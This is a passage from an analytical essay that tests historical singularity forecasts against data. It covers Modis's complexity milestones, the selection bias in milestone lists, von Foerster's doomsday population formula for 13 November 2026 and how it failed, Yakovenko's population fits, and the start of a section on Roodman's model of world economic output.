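| Milestone after the internet (1995) | Modis's exponential | Modis's logistic | Hyperbola ending in 2029 | Modis in 2025 |
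|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2008 | 2033 | 2012 | AI, 2023 |
| Second | 2015 | 2078 | 2020 | expected 2050–2052 |
| Third | 2018 | 2146 | 2024 | expected 2085–2092 |

(The 2002 paper put the first logistic milestone at 2038, because it counted the 38-year gap from 2000. Modis later counted it from 1995.)

In 2012 Modis saw no obvious candidate for a new milestone and took this as support for the logistic. In an update with the same title as the original paper, Modis (2020) wrote that none of the milestones the exponential predicted for 2008, 2015 and 2018 had appeared. He suggested that the milestone the logistic predicted for about 2033 might be a cluster of advances in AI, robotics, nanotechnology and bioengineering.

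Whether a milestone appeared in 2008 depends on who compiles the list. Modis recalled in 2012 that someone had told him Facebook belonged on the list, but he doubted that anyone would remember it in a thousand years. By 2025 his list had a milestone called "Artificial Intelligence, big data, social media", which he dates to 2023. Social media and big data were both widespread by about 2010, so another compiler could have given them a milestone of their own, close to the exponential's first date. The exponential would still have failed, because it predicted an infinite number of milestones by the early 2020s, and no reasonable way of counting would produce anything like that.

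The logistic forecast also missed. In *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence*, Modis (2025) counts AI as a milestone comparable to the internet and notes that it came ten years early. The miss is more serious than ten years suggests, because the 2002 curve peaked at a gap of about 38 years, the shortest it allowed, and the actual gap was 28 years. The shorter gap also raises the complexity that the internet added in 1995 from the expected 1/38 (0.026) to 1/28 (0.036). Modis still considers the new results largely compatible with the old ones.

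He reached them with new data on 128 events in 14 clusters, all from human history since the domestication of fire. The sources are Sagan's calendar, Boyer's list, a list that Modis made with a colleague, and 25 milestones from ChatGPT, which he checked and edited. He also emailed more than 100 Nobel laureates. Two of them and two other scientists looked at his list, and each suggested one or two additions. ChatGPT is doubtful as an independent source because it was trained on the same kinds of textbooks and timelines, possibly including Modis's own.

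The refitted peak lies about 70% of the way from the internet milestone to the AI milestone, or around 2015. The 2002 estimate was about 1990. The estimate has therefore moved 25 years later in 23 years, much as Johansen and Sornette's singularity date moved with the end date of their data.

The fit is weak evidence for a peak. Modis says everything before the Renaissance follows a pure exponential and hardly affects the bell curve. This leaves five complexity values to determine the bend, and the curve has three constants. He reports an R² of 0.985 for the logistic and doesn't report a rival fit. I fitted an exponential in milestone number to the same 13 values and got an R² of 0.98 with one fewer constant. It predicts the next two milestones at around 2040 and 2050. Fitting the exponential to the logarithms of the values also gives an R² of 0.98, but predicts the next milestone in 2029.

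Modis has also changed what the bell curve represents. In 2002 it showed how much complexity each milestone *added*, so total complexity would keep growing after the peak, but more slowly. In 2025 he called the same quantity complexity itself, and called the running total entropy, a measure of disorder. The new labels turned a forecast of slower growth into a forecast of decline without changing the calculation.

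*The Rise and Possible Decline of Societal Complexity* (Modis, May 2026) defends the new reading with an analogy. As cream mixes into coffee, disorder keeps rising, but the pattern is most complex halfway through, while the swirls are still visible. Modis suggests that civilization may be near the same point. But human societies, unlike a cup of coffee left to itself, constantly take in energy that they can use to build more structure. Even if the analogy held, it wouldn't show when the peak comes. The paper is more cautious than the earlier ones. It calls the milestone method a "heuristic indicator" and leaves open whether the acceleration will continue, though it still forecasts a milestone around 2050.

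New milestones can count against a particular peak date, but not against the logistic itself. If Modis had recognized new milestones in 2008, 2015 and 2018, he could hardly have kept a peak in 1990. But he decides what counts as a milestone and when it happened, and he gave no margin of error for 2033. Because a logistic starts out like an exponential, it will always fit at least about as well as one if its peak is free to move. Milestones that come earlier than predicted push the peak later, and those that come later pull it earlier.

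The forecast for 2050–2052 has the same weakness. The exponential I fitted on Modis's own scale puts the next milestone only about ten years earlier, which is the size of the error he has already accepted. A fair test would need other people to choose the milestones, using a definition written down in advance. If they recognized two new ones by 2045, the claim that the peak has passed would be very hard to defend.

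## Whether the acceleration in milestone lists is an artefact

People who compile lists of milestones know more about recent events than distant ones, care more about them and divide them more finely. The milestones they list could therefore be more closely spaced near their own time even if history had not sped up. Modis and Panov both compiled their lists around 2000, and the singularity dates fitted to those lists fall within about thirty years of that, as we would expect if this bias caused the apparent acceleration.

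The list that Modis used shows this uneven division. A single milestone, dated to 430 million years ago, covers the Cambrian explosion (when most major groups of animals appeared) and the first land plants, trees and reptiles. These events span more than 200 million years. The transistor and the internet, which are 45 years apart, count as two milestones. Modis's widening bins make this more likely, because events millions of years apart can share a bin in the distant past, while recent bins are only decades wide.

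### How selection can produce a hyperbola

Suppose that each milestone on a list lies at a fixed fraction q of the previous one's distance from the present. If one milestone lies T years back, the next lies qT years back, and the gap between them is (1 − q)·T. Korotayev's method divides one by the gap to get a rate:

rate = 1/((1 − q)·T)

This is an exact hyperbola that reaches infinity at the present. The exponent of T is 1 for any value of q, and the constant is 1/(1 − q), which equals 2 if q is 1/2. Here is an invented list by someone who follows the halving rule in the year 2000:

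| Date of milestone | Years before 2000 | Years to next milestone | Milestones per century |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1200 BC | 3,200 | 1,600 | 0.06 |
| AD 400 | 1,600 | 800 | 0.13 |
| 1200 | 800 | 400 | 0.25 |
| 1600 | 400 | 200 | 0.5 |
| 1800 | 200 | 100 | 1 |
| 1900 | 100 | 50 | 2 |
| 1950 | 50 | 25 | 4 |

Korotayev's constants for the two real lists, 2.054 and 1.886, correspond to q = 0.51 and q = 0.47. The fitted exponents, 1.003 and 1.01, also match the rule's prediction.

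A blog post, *Special Present fallacy explains accelerating paradigms shifts* (2006), suggests why a compiler might follow such a rule. The compiler wants to cover a very long period and include recent events that matter to readers, but on an ordinary timeline the recent events would pile up at one end. A logarithmic timeline instead gives equal space to each power of ten, such as 10, 100 and 1,000 years ago. If the compiler spreads events evenly along it, each event's distance from the present is a fixed fraction of the previous event's, which is the halving rule with a different fraction.

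The post also plots each gap between Modis's milestones against its distance from the present, and a straight line fits with an R² of 0.7. This only weakly supports the explanation, because the few oldest milestones dominate a plot with linear scales, and a real hyperbolic acceleration ending near the present would produce the same line.

Korotayev's log-log plot would typically have an R² of about 0.96 even if it showed 28 events scattered at random along a logarithmic scale from 4 billion years ago to 35 years ago. The real lists fit better because their gaps are more regular than random ones. That could reflect a regular process in history, but compilers would also produce this pattern if they merged events that were close together and looked for something to put in long empty stretches.

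Korotayev (2025), in *The 21st Century Singularity in the Big History Perspective*, reads the hyperbola to mean that major shifts came roughly once a century about 200 years before the singularity, once a millennium 2,000 years before it, and once every million years 2 million years before it. He says this makes perfect sense to him. It probably would to most people, since we already think of modern history in centuries, antiquity in millennia and fossils in millions of years, so the formula may describe that habit rather than a real acceleration.

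### Why two lists could agree without a law

Modis and Panov didn't need to copy each other for their curves to agree. A shared habit of choosing events would be enough.

Any constant ratio gives an exponent of 1. The constant depends mostly on the length of the list. Spreading 20 milestones evenly on a logarithmic scale, from 4 billion years to 35 years before the singularity date, gives a constant of 1.6. With 28 milestones it is 2.0, and with 40 it is 2.6. Panov's list has 20 entries and Modis's has 28, so it isn't surprising that both constants are near 2.

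The singularity date depends mainly on the last few gaps between milestones, because moving it by twenty years makes almost no difference to how well the earlier gaps fit. Modis and Panov both have a milestone in 1950, although Korotayev points out that they gave it totally different names (Panov's is the information revolution). The last milestone follows in 1995 for Modis and in 1991 for Panov. If these gaps of 45 and 41 years are half the time from 1950 to the singularity, it falls in 2040 or 2032, not far from the fitted dates of 2029 and 2027. Both men were writing around 2000, and both placed an important event half a century earlier.

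### Schmidhuber's halving list

In *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History*, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber lists milestones for which the time remaining until 2040, his end point, halves at each step. He then asks whether the list means anything. He measures time in human lifetimes of 80 years. Modern humans start to spread from Africa 512 lifetimes, or about 41,000 years, before 2040. The bow and arrow comes at 256 lifetimes, agriculture at 128 and writing at 64. The halving continues down to half a lifetime, in 2000, with personal computers and the World Wide Web.

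Schmidhuber allows each date an error of not much more than 10%. That is a generous margin for the older entries, and some events still fall outside it. The entry for 1400 includes the Reformation, which began in 1517, about 18% closer to 2040. The entry also includes a Eurasian empire, Chinese voyages of exploration, guns, printing in Europe and the beginning of the Scientific Revolution. With this many events to choose from, it would be hard to find a date without something important nearby.

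He was born in 1963 and would like to see the end point, which he says may lead him to notice patterns that suit him and ignore others. He says Kurzweil's historians may share a similar bias, since they are all contemporary. To illustrate, he imagines historians writing in 1525. They could have started with European printing in about 1444, then added the European discovery of America 48 years later and the Reformation 24 years after that. Since 48 + 24 + 12 + … adds up to 96, they would have expected history to converge in 1540.

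Schmidhuber then suggests that people and societies may devote equal memory to periods that double in length going back in time. Events from two to four lifetimes ago, for example, would get as much space as events from one to two lifetimes ago. The number of remembered events per year would then be inversely proportional to distance from the present, which is again a hyperbola. He raises this as a question and doesn't measure how much space real history books give to each period. The historians of 1525 are also a thought experiment, which shows how the bias could work but not that it shaped the modern lists.

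### Modis's admission and his reply

Modis raised the same problem in 2012, in a passage headed "Playing the Devil's Advocate". He wrote that society remembers fewer important events from further back in time, and that this alone would be enough to explain the pattern in his milestones. In that case, the apparent approach to a singularity would have nothing to do with 2045 or any other particular year.

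Modis returned to the passage in 2025 and conceded that it held some truth, but he gave three reasons for keeping the method. He argued that people are unlikely to forget the most important milestones. His forecasts also depend mainly on the six milestones since the Renaissance, which he considered too recent to have been forgotten. Finally, he argued that people usually recognize a great milestone at once, as they did with the internet and AI, so recent ones are unlikely to be missing.

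Modis's own lists cast doubt on the first reason. His 2002 list has ten milestones between 700,000 years ago and the Renaissance. His 2025 list has eight for the same period, and adds a new one for AI at the recent end. A recency effect would cause this change, with older milestones merging or dropping out as new ones arrive. The two lists draw on partly different sources, so a difference of two could easily have another cause. But the difference still shows that membership of the top group is less stable than his reply requires.

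The other two reasons address forgetting, but not how finely a compiler divides each period. Nobody has forgotten the eighteenth century, yet a compiler may still split the twentieth into more milestones. In the 2002 list, the Renaissance, the Industrial Revolution, modern physics and the transistor lie 539, 223, 100 and 50 years before 2000, so each distance is roughly half the one before. The milestones that matter most to Modis's forecasts therefore follow the suspicious pattern closely. Instant recognition of a milestone doesn't establish its importance either, because people may overrate what has just happened, a concern Modis himself had about Facebook.

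### Population as an outside check

In *How Singular Is the Twenty-First-Century Singularity?*, Korotayev (2020) considers whether the acceleration in milestone lists could come from the Weber–Fechner law, under which the smallest difference people notice is proportional to the size of what they are comparing. People notice a few grams added to a 100-gram weight but not to a 10-kilogram one. If the law applied to time, a gap of 50 years would seem large in the twentieth century and negligible in the Stone Age, so compilers would list events separately only when the gap between them was a large enough fraction of their distance from the present.

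Korotayev grants that this effect can produce a hyperbolic series, but he concludes that the two lists mainly reflect a real acceleration. In *Fresh Look at the Global History*, a review of the book that contains the chapter, Harper (2020) agrees that the chapter shows the hyperbolic pattern is real. Among the book's other contributors, the economist Graeme Snooks argues for an exponential trend instead, and Sergey Dobrolyubov accepts hyperbolic growth in general but proposes a model with a singularity in the year 3930.

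The acceleration can also be checked against world population, which is measured independently of the lists. In slides with the same title as his 2025 paper, Korotayev (2022) reports a correlation of 0.997 between population and the rate of milestones in the human part of Panov's list. For a separate list of technological transitions by Leonid Grinin and colleagues, the correlation is 0.992. He cites the economist Michael Kremer's explanation that each person has some chance of inventing something, so a larger population should produce new technology faster. The blogger behind the "special present" argument made a similar comparison in *Two breakthroughs per century per billion people* (2006), found that this ratio had held roughly steady over the last two thousand years, and suggested that population growth could explain the acceleration without any law of rising complexity.

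Population estimates don't depend on what people consider a milestone, so they are useful evidence that something really did speed up. Their correlation with the milestone lists is much less informative. The invented list in the table above contains no events at all, yet its rates have a correlation of 0.993 with a population that grows along a hyperbola ending in 2027. Almost any list whose intervals keep halving toward the present will give a similar result, because both curves rise steeply at the end and the last few points largely determine the correlation.

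The same goes for the finding that population grew by a similar factor between one milestone and the next. If population follows a hyperbola and the milestones are evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale ending near the hyperbola's singularity date, the factor has to be roughly constant. Korotayev (2020), in a Russian paper on complexity and population, notes that Grinin's list has almost twice as many transitions since the beginning of farming as Panov's, because it includes secondary ones. Grinin's list also shows a steady factor, though a smaller one. The pattern therefore appears at two quite different levels of detail, and seems to reflect even spacing more than the choice of which events count as major.

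This check covers only the period since about 40,000 BC, which contains the last eight of the 19 rates in Panov's list, so it can't support a hyperbola that runs through the previous 4 billion years. The simple ratio has also predicted poorly since 2006. At two milestones per century per billion people, there should have been about four between 1995 and 2023, but Modis counts only one, at the end of that period.

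I think the acceleration in human history is probably real. Archaeologists find the same basic type of hand axe across more than a million years, and a modern compiler's preference for recent events can't explain why the tools changed so little for so long. But this evidence comes from tools and population, and it doesn't require the growth to be hyperbolic. The exponent of 1, the constant near 2 and the date shortly after 2000 make the milestone lists look as if they follow a law, but the selection of events could produce all three without any acceleration.

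### Timewave Zero

Terence McKenna, an American writer on psychedelic drugs, went much further in fitting history to a curve. In the 1970s he developed Timewave Zero, a curve meant to track "novelty" through time. He derived it from the order of the 64 six-line figures in the *I Ching*, a Chinese divination text, by counting how many lines change from each figure to the next. The curve repeats its shape on smaller and smaller scales. It falls when novelty increases and reaches zero, the point of greatest novelty, at the end.

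Nothing in the *I Ching* ties this curve to the calendar, so McKenna slid it along history until its dips lined up with events he considered important. Using the bombing of Hiroshima as an anchor, he arrived at an end date in mid-November 2012, which he later moved to 21 December to match the end of a cycle in the Maya calendar. In 1996 the mathematician Matthew Watkins objected that one step in constructing the curve had no mathematical justification. A later revision had a different shape but the same end date, and supporters found that it matched history too. Nothing unusual happened on that date.

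Milestone lists rest on far better evidence than Timewave Zero, since they use scientific dates and anyone can repeat the calculations. But Timewave Zero shows that a match with history means little when the same person chooses the events, their importance and the position of the curve, already knowing what happened.

### Tests that could decide

Testing whether the acceleration is an artefact requires milestone lists that people wrote in 1800 or 1900. An ordinary hindcast, which would cut Modis's list off at 1900 and refit the curve, wouldn't settle the question. The remaining gaps still shrink toward 2000 because Modis chose those milestones around 2000.

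The two explanations make different predictions about such lists. A compiler in 1900 who halved the distance to the present with each milestone would include something near 1800, 1850, 1875 and 1888, and a hyperbola fitted to the list would reach its singularity close to 1900. If Korotayev's hyperbola is real and the compiler had no recency bias, the whole nineteenth century should contain only about one milestone, and the fitted date should still be somewhere near 2029. A mixture of bias and real acceleration would put the date between these two. The comparison would have to cover only human history since the invention of writing, because authors in 1800 or 1900 didn't have reliable dates for fossils or the age of the Earth. It would also need many chronologies, since a single author might have had unusual interests.

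Researchers could test Schmidhuber's suggestion more directly by measuring how much space successive editions of an encyclopedia give to each past century. If his memory rule is right, the distribution should keep the same shape and move forward with the date of publication.

Fixed inclusion rules would reduce the compiler's freedom to choose events. A rule might admit only changes that altered how at least a tenth of the world's people got their food, energy or information within a set number of generations. It would also have to define when related changes count as one event, or the compiler could still divide recent history more finely than earlier history. Jonathan Huebner counted innovations from a published chronology, so he did not choose the events himself, but his count inherits any bias in the chronology.

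Blind raters could help with the remaining judgments. One group of researchers would describe each event by its measurable effects, leaving out names and dates, and a second group would rate its importance. If recent events scored lower than they did with names and dates attached, the difference would estimate the bias toward recent events. Raters would still recognize the internet from almost any accurate description, so this would work better for less famous events.

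Nobody appears to have run any of these tests on Modis's or Panov's lists. The test using old chronologies would be the easiest, since many of these chronologies are already in libraries and the fitting takes a few minutes.

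## World population and the predicted date of 13 November 2026

World population gives a cleaner test than a list of milestones, because counting people doesn't require judging which ones are important. In 1960 three researchers at the University of Illinois published a formula for world population, with constants, a margin of error and the date on which the population would become infinite. That date, 13 November 2026, has now passed.

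### The 1960 argument

*Doomsday* (von Foerster, Mora and Amiot, 1960) argues that the human growth rate may rise with population size, because people can communicate and form coalitions. In the extreme case, humanity acts as a single player in a game against nature. A larger population then makes a stronger coalition, which copes better with hazards and improves living conditions, and this should raise the growth rate. The usual view is that crowding slows growth, as it does for fruit flies in a milk bottle. The flies compete for limited food, so their growth rate falls as their numbers rise, and the population follows a logistic curve.

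The authors wrote the growth rate as a₀·N^(1/k), where N is the population and the data determine a₀ and k. This is the power-law equation from the first section, with B = 1/k. They searched for published estimates of world population and found 24, running from the time of Christ to 1958, many of them in encyclopedias and almanacs. They dropped any that seemed only to repeat another source. Least squares then gave

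N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

The exponent of 0.99 makes B about 1.01, so the curve is almost exactly a simple hyperbola. The population estimates typically differed from the curve by 7%, and the predicted date had a margin of error of 5.5 years either way.

The choice of the exact day was a joke. The fitted date, 2026.87, falls in mid-November, and 13 November was von Foerster's birthday. The margin of error ran from spring 2021 to spring 2032, too wide to identify a particular day.

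The epidemiologist Mark Woolhouse argues that von Foerster designed the equation so that it had to end in doomsday. This is partly fair, because von Foerster and his co-authors tried no equation in which growth is faster than exponential but never becomes infinite. But their equation does allow for exponential growth, which the 24 estimates clearly ruled out.

They also defended the date with an informal hindcast. They wrote that, with the population figures of their own times, Charlemagne could have predicted doomsday to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. They added that they were extrapolating only 4% beyond their last data point, which is about right in calendar years. But according to the formula, population had doubled fewer than five times over the whole record and would double infinitely many times in the remaining 4%.

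### The record from 1960 to 2026

Mathematicians and demographers soon wrote to *Science* calling the work ridiculous and absurd, according to Head Topics' *Heinz von Foerster 2026 Doomsday Prediction Global Population Growth* (2026). Von Foerster and his co-authors defended it in a 1962 reply titled "'Projections' versus 'Forecasts' in Human Population Studies". A projection only works out what follows if a trend continues, so later events can't refute it. The original subtitle did contain such an "if", but in the 1960 paper they also claimed that "we can predict doomsday within approximately 10 years", and they expected technology to keep pace with population for at least three more generations.

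The table compares the formula with figures from the World Bank's *Population, Total for World*. The last column shows a simple alternative, exponential growth from the actual 1960 population at 1.9% a year, roughly the average rate of the 1950s. All populations are in billions.

| Year | 1960 formula | Actual | Formula compared with actual | Exponential at 1.9% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1975 | 3.6 | 4.1 | 12% too low | 4.0 |
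| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 | 5% too low | 5.3 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.2 | 12% too high | 6.5 |
| 2010 | 10.9 | 7.0 | 56% too high | 7.8 |
| 2023 | 46.9 | 8.1 | 5.8 times too high | 10.0 |

For the first three decades, people who checked the formula found that the population was larger than it predicted. Stuart Umpleby's *Papers on World Population* lists two such checks in *Science*, James Serrin's "Is Doomsday on Target?" (1975) and Umpleby's own "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule" (1987). The formula gives 4.7 billion for 1987, when the population reached 5 billion. Willms's *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* found that the population was still above the formula in 1994, about halfway between the formula's publication and the predicted date. The curves crossed at around that time, and by 2000 the formula was clearly too high.

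The growth rate would have revealed the problem much earlier. On this curve, the rate must equal 0.99 divided by the years remaining until the predicted date, which gives 1.6% in 1963, 1.9% in 1975 and 2.7% in 1990. The actual rate peaked at 2.28% in 1963, according to Statistics Times (2025), and then fell. Between 1975 and 1990 it averaged about 1.8%, while the formula required 2.3%. Population had therefore been growing too slowly for about a decade when Umpleby wrote that it was ahead of schedule. It was still above the curve partly because it had grown rapidly in the 1960s and partly because it had started higher, at 3.0 billion in 1960 according to the World Bank, compared with 2.8 billion from the formula.

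The exponential is closer to the actual population in every row of the table. It has the advantage of starting from the actual 1960 population, but raising the whole hyperbola by 8% to match that figure leaves it 21% too high in 2000. The hyperbola's thirty years of fairly good agreement with the population therefore gave no reason to prefer a curve with a singularity to one without.

The formula gave a population of 179 billion for one year before the predicted date. On 13 November 2026, the actual population was about 8.3 billion. Moving t* to the latest value within its margin of error, in spring 2032, and leaving the other constants unchanged still gives 33 billion for that day.

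### Why growth slowed

*In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026* (DeGeurin, 2026) quotes the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen as saying that von Foerster "got the picture right just as that picture ceased to be right." The demographer Dalkhat Ediev explains why in Tiroler Tageszeitung's *Warum am 13. November 2026 die Welt doch nicht untergeht*. The rapid population growth of recent centuries came mainly from falling death rates, especially among children. Once most children survived, further falls in mortality could add little to growth. Birth rates then fell too, and surveys almost everywhere find that people want about two children.

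Ediev also points out that human fertility has a biological limit, so nobody could have expected the hyperbola to work as a long-term forecast. The formula required the population to grow by 5.9% in 2010 and 14% in 2020, but even the highest national birth rates on record are only around 6 births a year per 100 people, before subtracting deaths. The curve therefore had to fail by about 2010, however many children people chose to have, and anyone could have worked this out in 1960 from a table of birth rates.

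Von Foerster and his colleagues proposed avoiding doomsday with a "peoplo-stat", a social control mechanism that would hold families to just over two children, though they thought it would be extraordinarily difficult to establish. The growth rate peaked only three years after their paper appeared, and IBTimes UK's *End of the World Prediction* attributes the later fall in fertility to contraception, women's education and employment, city life and changing family choices. Both points count against Head Topics' suggestion that the world followed von Foerster's advice. Ediev thinks people already had a built-in peoplo-stat.

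The Complexity Science Hub held a conference in Vienna to mark the predicted date, where participants also discussed whether a frightening forecast can prevent the disaster it describes. According to the institute's announcement, *13 November 2026 Doomsday Conference*, the event would cover both the value of von Foerster's attempt and the nonsense in it. Hindustan Times' *Doomsday predictions have value, even if they're wrong* reports that participants cited warnings about acid rain and the ozone layer, which came with a credible remedy and led governments to act. Luke Kemp, who studies existential risk, presented research suggesting that societies rarely collapse from a single cause, which is a reason to distrust a doomsday predicted from a single curve. Woolhouse thinks alarm about population did serious harm, because it encouraged forced sterilization in South Asia and led agencies to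 make food aid conditional on birth control.

Even if the warning had worked, the formula still wouldn't be a law. The paper based its argument on humans cooperating to change their circumstances, and a population that can do this can also change how many children it has.

### How uncertain the ancient figures are

The paper claimed that its formula fit two thousand years of population data, but the fit looks poor today for the older half of that period. Ediev says that the model matches the data exceptionally well from 1600 to about 1950, and the economist Javier Birchenall agrees. For the year 0, the formula gives 95 million people, while modern estimates range from about 170 million, nearly twice as many, to 400 million. For 10,000 BCE, the formula gives 16 million, which is too high, since estimates run from 1 million to 10 million.

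These ranges are wide because almost no one counted populations at the time. A Chinese census in AD 2 recorded nearly 60 million people. The Roman census under Augustus recorded more than 4 million citizens, but historians still disagree about whether that includes women and children. For most other places, scholars guess how many people a given kind of land could support, or work backwards from much later counts. Compilers then fill in the years between estimates. If they assume a constant growth rate, the series will look exponential between those estimates however the population actually changed.

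Such errors matter more for the claim that population growth follows a single law than for the singularity date. A hyperbola fitted only to data since 1700, like the one in the next study, gives a date that doesn't depend on estimates of Roman population. But nobody can show that one formula covers several thousand years if the early figures could be wrong by a factor of two or more.

### Yakovenko's four stages

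Yakovenko replaced the single hyperbola with several stages. The data run from 10,000 BCE, when there were perhaps 4.5 million people, to 2023. Everything before 1800 comes from HYDE, a Dutch database of historical reconstructions. The basic equation is

dN/dt = N/T + N²/C

Dividing by N gives the growth rate per person, which is the sum of a constant, 1/T, and a term that rises with population, N/C. Growth is nearly exponential while the population is small and the constant dominates, then becomes hyperbolic as the population grows and N/C dominates.

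From 10,000 to 3000 BCE, growth was roughly exponential with T = 2,800 years, or 0.036% a year. (The paper's abstract gives 2,080, but the calculations use 2,800.) The second term then became noticeable, and growth was slowly superexponential until about 1700. The same constants apply to both periods and put the singularity in the year 3130. If that curve had continued, there would now be about 0.8 billion people.

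Around 1700 the data turn sharply upward, and Yakovenko had to fit the equation again. The new constants put the singularity in 2030, 1,100 years earlier than the previous fit did. C fell from 10.9 × 10¹¹ to 2.63 × 10¹¹, so the part of the growth rate that depends on population roughly quadrupled for a given population. The new fit agrees with von Foerster about the last few centuries, but the change in constants contradicts the idea of one stable law.

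The early constants are also uncertain. Yakovenko's exponential reaches 55 million people in 3000 BCE, whereas Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones's *Atlas of World Population History* gives 14 million. With the *Atlas* figure and the same starting point, T would be about 6,200 years.

Yakovenko attributes the jump around 1700 to fossil fuels. From 1700 to 2000, atmospheric carbon dioxide rose almost linearly with population, by about 17.7 parts per million for each additional billion people. This is weak evidence about the cause, because any two quantities that rise smoothly and steeply over the same centuries will show a similar relationship. The timing also fits the explanation poorly, because the two fitted curves cross in 1693, when little coal was burned outside Britain and population growth had already sped up in places without steam engines. Fossil fuels are a more plausible explanation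 for growth after 1850 than for the jump around 1700.

### The avoided singularity

After 2000, population fell below even the refitted hyperbola. Yakovenko borrowed a method from quantum physics to bend the curve away from infinity:

1/N = √((t* − t)² + τ²) / C

Far from t*, the constant τ hardly matters and the formula is almost a hyperbola. Close to t*, τ keeps 1/N above zero, so the population peaks at C/τ and then declines. The best fit has τ = 32 years and a peak of 8.23 billion in 2030.

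The formula is symmetric, so it can only have its peak at t*, and population must fall afterwards as fast as it rose. The Russian physicist Sergei Kapitza had removed the infinity with a different curve, in which the yearly increase peaks at t* and the population keeps rising until it levels off. Yakovenko rejects this because the yearly increase had already peaked by about 2000, while the plot of 1/N puts t* at 2030. That is a good objection to Kapitza's curve, but it doesn't show that the symmetric one is right.

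Yakovenko also suggests that the turn came because the time population needs to grow substantially may be unable to fall below a human lifetime. That time kept getting shorter in the hyperbolic period, and its minimum in the fitted curve is 64 years, about a lifetime. This argument explains why growth would stop accelerating, but not why population would peak. Population growing at a steady 1% a year would stay within the same limit and never peak.

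The forecast diverged from World Bank data within a year. Yakovenko's curve rises by about 50 million people between 2023 and 2024, to 8.09 billion, while the World Bank's figure, reported in Trading Economics' *World*, rises by about 80 million, to 8.14 billion. At that pace, the Bank's series would have passed the predicted maximum of 8.23 billion in the second half of 2025. The slightly higher United Nations figures in Statistics Times reach it on 1 July 2025. The U.S. Census Bureau's *World Population Day* (2026) gives a lower estimate of 8.2 billion for July 2026, but it also projects 9 billion by 2039.

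Demographers expect a much later peak:

| Source | Peak population | Year of peak |
|---|---|---|
| Yakovenko's curve | 8.23 billion | 2030 |
| UN low-birth-rate scenario | 8.9 billion | 2053 |
| Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick | about 9 billion | 2056 |
| UN main projection | 10.3 billion | mid-2080s |
| U.S. Census Bureau | 10.6 billion | 2092 |

The main projection comes from the United Nations' *UN projects world population to peak within this century* (2024). It is still the latest because budget cuts have delayed the next edition until 2027, according to [Re]Group Weekly's *The Swing Voters of Multilateralism*. The projection may well be too high. Wood Mackenzie's *Falling fertility rates threaten long-term energy demand* (2026), which cites the low scenario, reports that the world fertility rate fell from 2.6 births per woman in 2007 to 2.2 in 2025. 红星新闻's *新研究：2026年全球生育率或首次跌破更替水平*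 (2026), a Chinese news report, reports that the economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick find no clear sign of the decline levelling off in any country.

Yakovenko allows for a delay of a decade or two, which he considers tiny on the scale of human history. An earlier peak than the UN expects is quite possible. The fall after the peak is less believable. The curve drops to 5.82 billion by 2062, an average loss of 75 million people a year. A little over 60 million people now die each year, so at today's number of deaths the population wouldn't shrink that fast even with no births.

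### What the failed fit can teach

The acceleration was real even though the predicted date was wrong. Population growth rose from a few hundredths of a percent a year in early farming times to more than 2% in 1963, and no plausible correction to the ancient figures would remove a change that large. The failed prediction also doesn't refute the idea behind the formula. Ediev thinks the historical fit may reflect a real feedback, because larger populations produce more knowledge, which keeps more people alive. Kremer tested a version of that idea with regressions on very long population series. A feedback can operate for centuries and still stop when another factor, in this case the number of children people want, begins to determine growth.

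Birchenall describes the mistake as treating a temporary demographic change as a permanent law, and warns against repeating it with population decline. He mocks forecasts of depopulation by applying Japan's current rate of natural decrease to the whole planet until nobody is left. He is similarly cautious about technology and AI, where progress may be rapid without accelerating forever.

Population growth, though, ran into a limit that was easy to identify, because a woman can have only so many children. Computing speed and economic output have no such limit, so the end of hyperbolic population growth is poor evidence that they must slow down too. Anyone who fits a hyperbola to them can still ask how fast the quantity would have to grow ten or twenty years before t*, and whether anything could make it grow that fast. For population, growth at the required rate could already be ruled out in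 1960.

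## World economic output over ten thousand years

Gross world product (GWP) reflects technology better than population does, because it also rises when each person produces more. It is therefore a fairer test of whether growth follows an accelerating law. In the most thorough attempt, *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2020), David Roodman of the grant-making organization Open Philanthropy fitted such a law to twelve thousand years of output and got a median singularity date of 2047.

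### How ideas could speed up growth

Any number of farmers can use the idea of a plough at the same time, unlike the plough itself. A larger population has more people who might come up with such ideas, better ideas raise output, and higher output supports more people.

*Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman, 2020) gives a numerical example of faster-than-exponential growth. An economy starts with one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output. Over a generation it reinvests enough to add one unit to each input. Doubling labour, capital and skills doubles output, and doubling technology doubles it again, so output rises to 4. In the next generation each input gains 4 units, rising from 2 to 6, and output grows ninefold to 36. If technology stays at one unit, output grows exponentially instead, from 1 to 2 to 4 to 8.

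In 1993 Kremer turned this idea into an equation for population. He assumed that technology improves at a rate proportional to the number of people, and that people live near subsistence, so better technology leads to population growth rather than higher incomes. Population then grows in step with technology, so its growth rate is proportional to its size, which gives the hyperbola with B = 1.

Kremer tested the equation on population estimates going back a million years. He compared the growth rate between each pair of dates with the population at the earlier one. Roodman reports that Kremer's estimates of B included 1.03 and, for data ending in 1960, 1.22 (standard error 0.11). Roodman's method gives only 0.56 for population since 10,000 BCE. In simulated histories with a known B, estimates from Kremer's method scattered nearly three times as widely around the true value as those from Roodman's,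 but even that much scatter would seldom produce an estimate of 1.03 if the true value were 0.56. The estimate therefore seems to depend heavily on both the period and the statistical method.

### Where the ancient figures come from

Nobody measured world output before modern times. The economist Angus Maddison spent much of his career estimating it. His figures cover the years 1, 1000 and 1500, then become more frequent towards the present. An early version of his series began in 1820, and in 1998 another economist, Brad De Long, extended it back to one million BCE.

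De Long noticed that from the early nineteenth century until about the Second World War, output per person was higher when population grew faster, by about $1,165 for each percentage point. He applied this relationship to Kremer's population growth rates to estimate output per person in the distant past. His ancient figures therefore contain no evidence about incomes apart from the population estimates. He added an extra fourfold increase between 1800 and 2000 to allow for better and more varied goods.

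Maddison later published estimates for earlier dates, which gave a partial check on De Long's method. By that method, output per person rose from $404 to $494 between the years 1 and 1000, while Maddison estimated that it fell slightly, from $467 to $453.

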